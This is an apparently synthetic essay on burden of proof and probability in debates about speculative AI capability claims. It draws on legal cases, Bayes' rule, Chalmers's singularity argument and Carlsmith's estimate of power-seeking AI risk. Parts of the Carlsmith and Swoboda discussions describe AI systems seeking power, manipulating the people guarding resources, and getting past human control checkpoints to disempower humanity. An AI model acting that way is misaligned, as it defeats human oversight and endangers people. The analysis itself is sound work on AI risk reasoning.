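# Burden of proof in debates about speculative AI capability claims

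## What a burden of proof is and how it enters debates about AI

A burden of proof is one party's duty to supply evidence in a dispute; if that party fails, the other party's position stands. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. Lawyers have worked out both ideas in the most detail, because a trial has to end in a verdict. Philosophers have applied them to ordinary argument, where people use "burden of proof" more loosely to mean that a party must support her position once an opponent challenges it (Bodlović 2020). Debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on this broad sense. Many of them concern a capability claim, a statement that AI systems can do a specific thing or will be able to do it by some date. Nobody can yet check a claim about 2028, so people easily shift from discussing the evidence to arguing about who should supply it.

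Suppose a forecaster claims that if AI systems carry out months-long AI research projects without human help by the end of 2028 (A), then AI progress will become several times faster (B). Three listeners accept this conditional. A journal referee replies that B is startling, so the forecaster must prove A before anyone takes the argument seriously. A logician replies that A is only a supposition, so nobody has established B. A minister replies that B would be grave, so the government should prepare now without waiting for proof of A.

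These replies conflict less than they seem to. The logician can be right that nobody has established B, and the minister can still be right to prepare for it. The referee demands a certain amount of evidence from the forecaster, and providing it might or might not change what the minister should do. Some legal terms help show where the three do disagree.

### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

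Legal writers usually split the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the party who bears it loses if the decider remains in doubt. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, illustrate the difference with a homicide case. A defendant who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it, or her defence fails. If she does, the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. If the evidence remains balanced, the court acquits her.

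The burden of persuasion stays with one party for the whole trial, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, also describe a tactical burden, which is only an estimate of which side is currently losing and so needs to respond. When someone in a debate about AI says that the burden has shifted, the tactical burden may well be the only one that has.

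Legal standards of proof range from a scintilla of evidence, the weakest, through a preponderance of the evidence (English lawyers say "the balance of probabilities") and clear and convincing evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require. People arguing about AI seldom agree on which standard applies. The referee wants the forecaster to "prove" A, but he has not said whether he means more likely than not or something close to certainty. Two people who agree on who bears the burden can still misunderstand each other about how much proof is needed.

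The case of the *Popi M* shows how the parts of a burden of proof work together. The *Popi M*, an old cargo ship in poor repair, sank in calm seas off Algeria in August 1978 after water poured through a hole in the side of its engine room. The owners claimed on insurance that covered "perils of the sea", suggesting that the ship had collided with a submerged submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine collision extremely improbable, but he found for the owners because he had rejected the insurers' theory and theirs was the explanation that remained.

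In *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), the House of Lords reversed the result. Lord Brandon held that the owners bore the burden of persuasion throughout and that the insurers had no duty to prove a cause of their own, even though they had chosen to suggest one. The trial judge had overlooked the option of saying that the evidence left him in doubt, in which case the owners would lose. Lord Brandon added that ruling out the alternatives works only for someone who knows all the relevant facts, and here some were unknown because the ship had sunk in deep water.

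The forecaster is in much the same position as the shipowners. If she shows that none of the obstacles her critics name would prevent A, that should raise anyone's estimate of A somewhat. But it does not prove A, because there may be obstacles nobody has thought of.

### Why a court needs a default

A court must decide a case even when the evidence is poor. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, Baroness Hale said that a judge may not sit on the fence, and Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. The court must treat a disputed fact as either having happened or not having happened, and when the judge is in doubt, the burden of proof determines which.

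Calegari and Sartor turn this into a formal model with two passes. The first labels each argument accepted, rejected or undecided without considering burdens. The second uses the burden of persuasion to settle arguments left undecided. In one of their examples, a patient has certainly suffered harm, and the law makes the doctor liable unless she shows that she was not negligent. The evidence on whether she followed the medical guidelines is balanced, so everything except the harm is undecided after the first pass. Because the doctor bears the burden, she is liable after the second. If the patient bore it instead, the doctor would not be liable on the same evidence. When the evidence is this thin, the verdict depends mostly on who bears the burden.

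*In re B* also shows a drawback of such a default. The trial judge had to say whether a child was likely to suffer harm in future, but he could not decide whether sexual abuse had taken place. The House of Lords held that unproved allegations could not support a finding of future risk, so a real possibility of abuse counted for nothing in the prediction. Baroness Hale reasoned that the threshold protects both children and parents from intervention on mere suspicion. That is a good reason in a family court, but the rule would be a strange one for a forecaster. As in the AI example, B depends on an uncertain A, and a forecaster who treated every unproved A as false would throw away most of what she knew.

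Unlike a court, a researcher assessing a speculative claim about AI capabilities doesn't have to reach a verdict. They can call the claim 10% likely, or 40%, and revise the figure next month. Hahn and Oaksford objected in 2007 to applying legal burdens of proof to everyday argument, calling it a "hasty transference". They argued that courts make practical decisions, whereas a discussion often aims only to raise or lower people's confidence in a claim, in which case it need not matter whether that confidence crosses a particular threshold. Walton and Macagno reply that the two settings share a structure. On their account, the burden for a whole discussion has three parts: the participants, the thesis that someone must prove or cast into doubt, and the standard for success. The participants set these at the start, and smaller burdens then arise with each move. They say that without such a thesis,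 nobody can tell whether an argument is relevant.

They concede that many everyday exchanges have no agreed opening, but hold that one can infer the missing parts from context. That works well enough for a staged debate with a motion and an audience, but less well for a quarrel about AI that runs for years across blog posts and interviews, joined by new people who have agreed to nothing. On the narrower question of how confident to be in A, Hahn and Oaksford seem to have the stronger argument.

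When a debate has a default position, the side that holds it has the *presumption*, meaning that its position stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century English logician and churchman, brought the idea into the theory of rhetoric. He compared the presumption to ground that one side already occupies, and placed the burden of proof on whoever disputes that side's position. The forecaster therefore carries the burden when doubt about A is the default, while the sceptic carries it among people who already expect A.

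Ehninger and Brockriede, in a textbook on debate, treat a presumption as a convention that gives an argument a starting point. A presumption against a claim is not evidence that the claim is unlikely, though it is easy to mistake it for that. The presumption of innocence, for example, does not mean that most defendants are innocent, or that the judge thinks a particular defendant is.

This confusion has done harm in medicine. Doctors long believed that stomach acid caused ulcers and, according to a FutureLearn course, dismissed researchers who blamed a bacterium, *H. pylori*. In 1988 those researchers clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role in a double-blind trial comparing antibiotics with the standard treatment, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default therapy until 1994. The course quotes the view that the profession had placed "too heavy a burden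 on the bacterial theory". However, people remember this case because the researchers were right, and it doesn't show how many bad theories the same caution kept out.

### Who argues next, what to believe, what to do

"The burden of proof is on you" can be a claim about who must argue next, what it is reasonable to believe, or what to do now.

Who must argue next depends on what each person has claimed. Walton and Macagno separate a *dissent*, in which one party defends a thesis and the other only doubts it, from a *dispute*, in which each defends a thesis. A critic who says "you have not shown that A will happen" is dissenting and needs to offer little more than good questions. If she says "A will not happen by 2028", she has made her own capability claim and must give evidence for it. Critics easily move from the first statement to the second, and forecasters make the opposite mistake when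 they treat the lack of a disproof as support for their claims.

Logicians call that slide the argument from ignorance, and Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) examines how it and two other traditional fallacies relate to the burden of proof. Walton and Macagno cite Gaskins, a critic of the legal practice, who gave the argument's form as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". The legal scholar Allen replied that the form is legitimate in court because a trial has to reach a decision under uncertainty and everyone knows the standards beforehand. An argument about AI research in 2028 usually doesn't have to reach a decision, and usually has no standards that everyone knows beforehand.

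Whether it is reasonable to believe a claim depends on all the evidence, including evidence neither side has raised, and not on whose turn it is to argue. If the forecaster has to stop speaking halfway through the debate, A does not become less likely.

Deciding what to do now again requires a default, though it need not be the court's. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore imagined a man who wants an investor to put money into his property, while an opponent advises against it. If the investor remains in doubt, she keeps her money. The owner therefore bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. The opponent can win without saying anything, but silence is risky because he cannot tell how little it might take to persuade her. A minister deciding whether to act on a forecast about AI is in the investor's position. The forecaster bears the risk of nonpersuasion as long as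 the minister does nothing when in doubt.

Doing nothing may not be the right default. Walton and Macagno point out that when people deliberate about what to do, no one has a burden of proof at the start. Whoever later makes a proposal should be ready to defend it. "Wait for more evidence" is also a proposal, and it may have drawbacks.

The minister cannot argue that A is more likely because B would be grave. Baroness Hale said in *In re B* that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability", and she refused to let serious consequences change the standard for finding facts. The minister can accept this. She claims that a government should act on A at a lower probability than it would need to assert A. This is a claim about policy, which the referee has not yet argued against.

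### Possible, probable, or due by a date

Removing the date from A leaves the weaker claim that AI systems will at some time carry out months-long research projects unaided. A still weaker claim is that such systems are possible. Anyone who accepts A must accept both weaker claims, but someone can accept those without accepting A, so A can never be more probable than its undated version. Somebody can consistently be almost certain that such systems are possible and give A a 5% chance.

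A single working example proves that something is possible. Without one, a forecaster can still argue that no step of the work is beyond a machine in principle. Someone who claims the work is impossible has a harder job, because her argument has to cover every system anyone might ever build.

To show that a capability will *probably* arrive, a forecaster needs more than a single success under favorable conditions. She has to weigh the evidence on both sides and say how similar claims have turned out before. If she gives a date, she also needs evidence of how fast systems are improving at the task, how far they still have to improve, and what could interrupt them, such as a shortage of money or chips. A critic can challenge the date on any of these grounds without disputing that the capability is possible. People lose track of this distinction and take a defense of the possibility as support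 for a date such as 2028, or a refutation of that date as proof that the capability can never arrive.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

For the question of what to believe there is a rule that needs no burden of proof at all. It starts from a prior, the probability given to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The evidence enters through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

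posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Written out for a claim A and evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not A)]

Suppose the referee gives A prior odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A test then produces a result that is 20 times as probable if A is true as if A is false. The odds become 20 to 99. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 20/119, or about 17%.

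Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are true, and evidence turns up for 80% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones. That is 80 true claims and 396 false ones, so about 17% of the claims with evidence (80 of 476) are true.

A is still probably false even though the evidence was strong, which is why there is some truth in the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring A from that prior to an even chance. A second result as strong as the first would raise the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80%, if the two results were independent. Two scores from similar tests of the same system would not be independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

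A civil court would enter 17% as a zero. The referee can keep it as 17%, and the minister can plan with it.

The rule does not determine the prior. If the forecaster had started at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, the same test result would have raised her odds to 20 to 4, or about 83%. She and the referee would then agree on the likelihood ratio of the evidence but still disagree widely about A. Telling her to prove A would not help much, because each has made a claim about where to start and each should defend it.

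## What follows from "if A then B" when A is uncertain

Suppose the referee and the forecaster compromise and give A (unaided months-long AI research by the end of 2028) a probability of 0.5. They also agree that if A happens, B (much faster AI progress) has a probability of 0.6. Together, these figures put the probability of B between 0.3 and 0.8, though neither is itself an estimate of that probability.

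### The range for B

B can come about with A or without it, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The first part is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The second depends on how likely B is without A, and the two of them have said nothing about that. The answer could be 0, if only A would speed up progress, or 1, if progress is going to speed up anyway. This gives a floor and a ceiling:

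P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A) × P(B | A) + 1 − P(A)

With the agreed figures, P(B) is between 0.30 and 0.80. The width of this range is 1 − P(A). If P(A) were 0.9, P(B) would be between 0.54 and 0.64, and if P(A) were 0.1, P(B) would be between 0.06 and 0.96. Lowering P(A) therefore reduces the minimum value of P(B) and raises the maximum. A sceptic who argues P(A) down from 0.5 to 0.1 makes P(B) harder to estimate, unless she also says how likely B is without A.

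People tend to forget that second number because the conditional covers only the case where A is true. AI progress might also speed up without A, because companies acquire far more computing power, because human researchers find a better training method, or because AI systems that still need supervision make those researchers much quicker. If these possibilities give B a 10% chance without A, P(B) is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. P(B) is 0.30 if B is defined narrowly as a speed-up that A causes, but a minister preparing for fast progress has little reason to care what caused it.

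### How doubt adds up across premises

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) asked what someone should think about the conclusion of a valid argument when she believes the premises but isn't sure of them. Ernest Adams and Howard Levine had given an answer in a 1975 paper. They define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

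The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If an argument has two premises, each with a probability of 0.95, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With ten such premises the lower bound falls to 0.50, and with twenty it falls to zero.

The lottery paradox is the extreme case. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has only a 0.001 chance of being false. Together, the statements about all thousand tickets imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Someone who accepts each statement because it is nearly certain, and ignores the small doubts, will therefore reach a false conclusion.

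Applying the result to "A; if A then B; therefore B" requires deciding what the conditional means. Introductory logic courses treat it as "either A is false or B is true", so it fails only when A happens and B doesn't. On the agreed figures, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding the 0.5 uncertainty of A gives 0.7, so the probability of B is at least 0.30, the same minimum as before.

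But on this reading, a referee who gives A a 1% chance must give "if A then B" at least a 99% chance, whatever B is, because the conditional is true whenever A is false. He would even have to accept "if AI systems do months-long research projects unaided, all progress will stop." Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, warned that the standard logical treatment of "if" leads to fallacies, and proposed judging such inferences by when people are justified in making them. In a debate about AI, it is more useful to agree on P(B | A), the probability of B given A, than on the textbook conditional, which a sceptic can grant merely by doubting A.

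Adams's result gives only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. The conclusion may be far more probable than that bound, because people often give poor arguments for things that are true.

### Two opposite errors

Enthusiasts sometimes treat B as established because "if A then B" is. The forecaster explains how automated research would speed up progress, and her audience starts discussing how to cope with the speed-up, although nobody has argued for A. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, criticized this inference under the name "if and then". Even if her explanation raises P(B | A) to 0.95, a 10% chance of A guarantees only that P(B) is at least 0.095.

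Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat B as false because A is unproved. They first infer that A is false because nobody has proved it, which is an argument from ignorance. They then infer that B is false because A is false, overlooking any other way B could happen.

The first step is sometimes reasonable, because missing evidence counts against a claim if that evidence would probably have turned up were the claim true. Suppose AI systems have a 70% chance of passing some demanding test this year if A is going to come true, and a 10% chance otherwise. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is one third, because failure had a probability of 30% if A is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who began at even odds should now give A a probability of 25%.

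The mere absence of proof does not change the probability of A when A is a claim about the end of 2028. Nobody could have proved such a claim by now, whether or not it is true, so the absence of proof is equally probable either way and its likelihood ratio is 1. A critic who wants to lower the probability of A should name a result that ought to have appeared already if A were true, but hasn't.

### Chalmers's chain from AI to superintelligence

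Arguments about AI often link several conditionals, so that the "then" of one becomes the "if" of the next. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out a well-known example that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would be better at designing machines, and could therefore design an even better one.

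Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly reworded, his argument is:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
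4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

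He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can keep improving, as they have improved almost every program. The third depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the most crucial assumption in his argument for the third premise.

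How far intelligence rises depends heavily on whether returns diminish. If each generation of systems is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one, as in an example Chalmers gives (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

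Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that ever-smaller increases approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions require every step to be at least as large as a fixed minimum. That answers the charge that the argument is invalid but leaves open whether a step of that size will always be available. Most of the uncertainty about the conclusion as Chalmers words it seems to come from that question.

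Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or AI systems choose not to build a more intelligent successor. Doubts of this kind don't count against his argument, because every line of it includes the condition "absent defeaters". But as Prinz (2013) noted, the likelihood of superintelligence (AI++) therefore depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Someone who gives AI++ an 80% chance if there are no defeaters, and a 50% chance that there are none, can say only that AI++ is at least 40% likely. Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

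A date such as 2028 instead makes the first premise harder to defend. Chalmers allowed centuries for that premise to come true. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers also used the chain to divide the burden of proof. He held that opponents should say which step fails and why, and that proponents should argue that no such obstacle exists. The philosopher David Thorstad later accused proponents of neglecting this duty. Chalmers reported only partial success with the opponents. Of the seven commentators he counted as wholehearted sceptics, three engaged with his arguments in detail.

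A chain of conditionals is reliable only if the circumstances stay the same from one link to the next. For example, someone might argue that if AI companies run out of money and dismiss their researchers, AI systems will do whatever research remains without human help, and that if AI systems do research without human help, progress will become several times faster. They might then conclude that if AI companies run out of money, progress will become several times faster. Each premise is plausible alone, but the second relies on AI systems having taken over the research because they were good at it. This error can be avoided by judging each link as if everything earlier in the chain had happened.

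### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each link in such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. His argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them.

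| Premise, supposing all earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
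| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Quite small changes to those probabilities would be enough, since raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% each brings the product to about 12%.

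Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His low and high estimates for the six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He still thinks that rough numbers help people disagree productively and that a phrase like "significant risk" does not.

The 5% is a lower bound, like the 0.30 for B, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Adding so little assumes that catastrophe is very unlikely unless all six premises hold, which is a separate judgment that the multiplication doesn't establish.

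### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thinks that people who estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages usually end up with too low a number, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave him little chance of completing it. In a passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that Silver had probably judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump at the outset, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump get through the earlier ones.

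Treating related stages as independent can greatly change the estimate for A. Suppose the forecaster splits A into three stages: AI systems complete week-long projects, then months-long projects with human help, and finally months-long projects without it. If each stage seems 50% likely today, multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%. But suppose all three stages depend on whether current training methods keep working, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Each stage has a 90% chance if the methods keep working and a 10% chance if they don't. The probability that all three stages succeed is then 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001, or 36.5%.

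Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer if the later stages' chances are updated after each success instead of left at 0.5. If the first stage succeeds, the methods are probably working, so the second stage has an 82% chance. If that succeeds too, the third has an 89% chance. The product of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 is about 36.5%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each stage of an argument a probability near 50%. Multiplying n stages then gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six stages give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

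If that were so, Carlsmith's estimate should rise when he uses fewer premises. His appendix has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, slightly lower than his estimate with six. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six and had tried to make his figures consistent.

Soares's own figures are a better test. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, a product of 77%. He then quickly assigned numbers to the six-premise version and got 69%, which he took as a sign that he had fallen into the fallacy a little himself. Splitting the argument into more premises seems to have lowered his answer by only eight points, so the gap between 5% and 77% must come mostly from the two men's different beliefs about AI.

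### Several routes to one outcome

Soares also argues that forecasters should use disjunctions more. A conjunctive argument needs every step to hold, while a disjunctive one needs only one of several routes to work. If B could come about in three independent ways, each with a 20% chance, it has about a 49% chance of happening (1 − 0.8³). A critic who shows that each route is unlikely to work has therefore not shown that B is unlikely.

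How much this changes Carlsmith's estimate depends on how likely catastrophe is when at least one of his premises is false. That chance would have to be about 47% for the total to reach 50%. Carlsmith says he would feel far less worried if he learned that a premise was false, and he doubts that the routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out make up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be about 10%. Soares mentions some extra probability from such routes but reaches 77% without it, so his case against the 5% doesn't depend on them.

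The result can still depend on which side has to satisfy all the conditions. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument in terms of survival, to counter the feeling that a low number is more sceptical. Soares objects that this version is disjunctive, because humanity survives if any one premise fails, so it was bound to give 95%. He instead sketches a conjunctive argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

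Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three. Soares had found the same weakness in the argument for catastrophe, and here it appears in an argument about survival. Both accept that some claims really are conjunctive. Carlsmith's example is a forecast that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark eats him. Such a forecast deserves a tiny probability, and multiplying to reach it is not a fallacy.

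Sceptics about AI risk use long chains too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs one from the popular press. Before a superintelligent system could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at any of these five points. If they had a 50% chance of stopping the threat at each one, the danger would seem to be about 3%.

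Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come after the system exists, and that a superintelligence could probably acquire resources without human help or manipulate the people guarding them. A system that could get past one checkpoint could probably get past the next, so the later ones add much less protection than the multiplication suggests. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger here than against Carlsmith, who tried to judge each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

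### What proof of A would do for B

If the forecaster proved A, the probability of B would be 0.6, so the referee would still not have proof of B. If someone disproved A, the probability of B would be whatever it is without A, which arguing about A can't settle. If that figure is 0.1, the probability of B is now 0.35, and learning whether A is true would move it up or down by 25 percentage points. Evidence about A is therefore worth asking for, but people can give B a probability before they have it.

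While A is uncertain, the referee can fairly stop the forecaster from stating B as a fact. But to claim that B is unlikely, the referee has to show that P(A) and P(B | not A) are both low, because P(B) can be no greater than their sum. He can't show either by refusing to believe A until someone proves it. If he can show that A has a 5% chance and that B has a 3% chance without A, then B has at most an 8% chance.

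Someone who demands proof of the capability claim may also be asking for proof of the wrong thing. In the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, that claim is that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith gave it 65%, and Soares, who had a somewhat broader class of systems in mind, gave it 85%. They disagreed much more about the two later premises, which Carlsmith put at 35% and 20% and Soares put at 95% each. If someone proved the capability claim to both of them and neither changed his other estimates, Carlsmith would put the risk of catastrophe at 7% and Soares would put it at 90%.

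## The view that an unproven "if" should not steer attention or policy

The referee and the forecaster can put bounds on B (much faster AI progress) while A (unaided months-long AI research by the end of 2028) is still uncertain. Some critics think such exercises do harm even when the arithmetic is right. They say that people who keep discussing what would follow from A soon forget that nobody has shown A to be likely, and then give B attention and public money that should go to existing problems.

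### How the "if" disappears

The best-known version of this complaint comes from a dispute about nanotechnology. In the 2000s, many ethicists were debating mind-reading implants, unlimited lifespans and machines that would assemble goods molecule by molecule. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described how such things came to seem urgent when people dropped the "if" and demanded attention for the consequences of merely possible technologies. He called this foreshortening the conditional.

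One of his examples is about ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. That claim is reasonable, but the shortened version accuses anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. In the AI case, "if A, then progress becomes several times faster" might become "we have until 2028 to prepare for progress several times faster".

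Trend lines make the shortening easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress", but they contain neither a claim that the rate would continue nor any questioning of it. The phrase could mean that the speed grows by the same multiple or by the same amount in each period. At eight bits a letter, speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 6,000 bits a minute. If the speed multiplied by 20 every four years, patients would reach that figure around 2013. If it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years, reaching it would take more than 600 years.

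Nordmann cites global warming as a threat that people handled better. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow or stop it, and nobody asked ethicists to prepare for life under water. He concludes that anyone who wants attention for a future threat should produce evidence of it, and he accuses the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord of reversing this burden. They had suggested that much of the opposition to enhancing human abilities came from a bias towards the status quo, which he took to mean that people who declined to prepare for enhancement had to justify themselves.

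Nordmann found the same reversal in a remark by Bostrom about AI. Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as treating two outcomes as equally likely because neither is certain. That seems unfair, since Bostrom's conclusion requires only that human-level AI by 2050 is likely enough to consider. But the quoted passage gives no evidence for that weaker claim either.

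Nordmann also argues that nobody can intelligibly imagine being something other than human. Even if this argument undermines theories of human enhancement, it doesn't affect A, which describes work that people already do and would recognise.

### Whether speculation uses up attention

Nordmann argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures. Defenders of speculative ethics replied that ethicists and scientists should choose scenarios by how much value they can protect or create by thinking about them. By that measure, an unlikely scenario can still deserve more attention than a likely one if it is bad enough, just as ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome when the damage would be sufficiently severe. If ethicists discussed only what was no longer speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance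 while they were developing a technology. People also judge likelihood badly, because how probable a scenario seems tends to depend on whether they like it, know it and feel in control of it. A rule against implausible scenarios would make the choice of topics depend on those feelings.

This is a good answer to someone who ignores a scenario merely because it is speculative, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence about A. To compare a severe outcome with a mild one, people need at least a rough idea of how likely each is. Otherwise, the worst outcome anyone imagines would always take priority.

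In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, a scholar of science policy, responded to the defenders' claim that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. They said this leaves out what ethicists could have done with the time. While ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts that no device could read, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation. Doctors were already using it to help patients with Parkinson's disease, and it could also alter moods and even personalities.

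The example shows that ethicists neglected a present problem, but not that they would have taken it up if they hadn't been discussing mind-reading. They might have written about something else, or attracted less funding. Nordmann and Rip make a stronger point when they complain that hardly anyone had an incentive to check the promises made for nanotechnology, or to hold people to account for them. They proposed more discussion of which promises deserved belief, and that requires looking closely at predictions.

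Nordmann allows more speculation than his slogan suggests. He accepts that philosophers can use improbable scenarios to learn about human values, provided they don't mistake them for foresight. He also says that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it underwrites currently funded research. AI companies are spending money on systems meant to do research, so this work passes that test. By his standard, then, people may ask today how credible the companies' claims are and what problem the work would solve, without first deciding whether it will succeed by 2028.

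### The critique carried over to AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied the idea of foreshortening to academic writing on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers left after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. They found many calculated probabilities and dates. One paper suggested that language agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers think such numbers look objective and so give their authors unearned authority.

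They also report that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. If the forecaster in the running example gives A a date, she should therefore say who will pay for the computing and where the chips will come from.

Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence doesn't justify this conclusion. The 81 papers support the claim poorly, but it may have better support elsewhere. The review excluded publications without peer review, which the reviewers say dominate this debate. They also concede that speculation can free people from established habits of thought, but they want authors to tie it to known economic and material conditions.

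The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes a harsher attack in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a conference paper that appeared as a preprint in February 2026. He argues that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure how close AI is to human level. He adds that a breakthrough such as human-level AI would be a unique event, so forecasters can't calibrate predictions of it against precedents. He concludes that, because of these limits, most AI speculation has no legitimacy in policymaking.

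The objection about definitions is weaker against A than against "human-level AI", because no one needs to settle what intelligence is to check whether a system completed a three-month research project without help. The objection about uniqueness would count equally against every new technology, since each arrives for the first time only once. Grba spends much of the paper on the politics, money and misconduct of people who worry about AI. Those facts may be reasons to check their claims more carefully, but they don't show how probable A is.

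### Lazar's technological horizon

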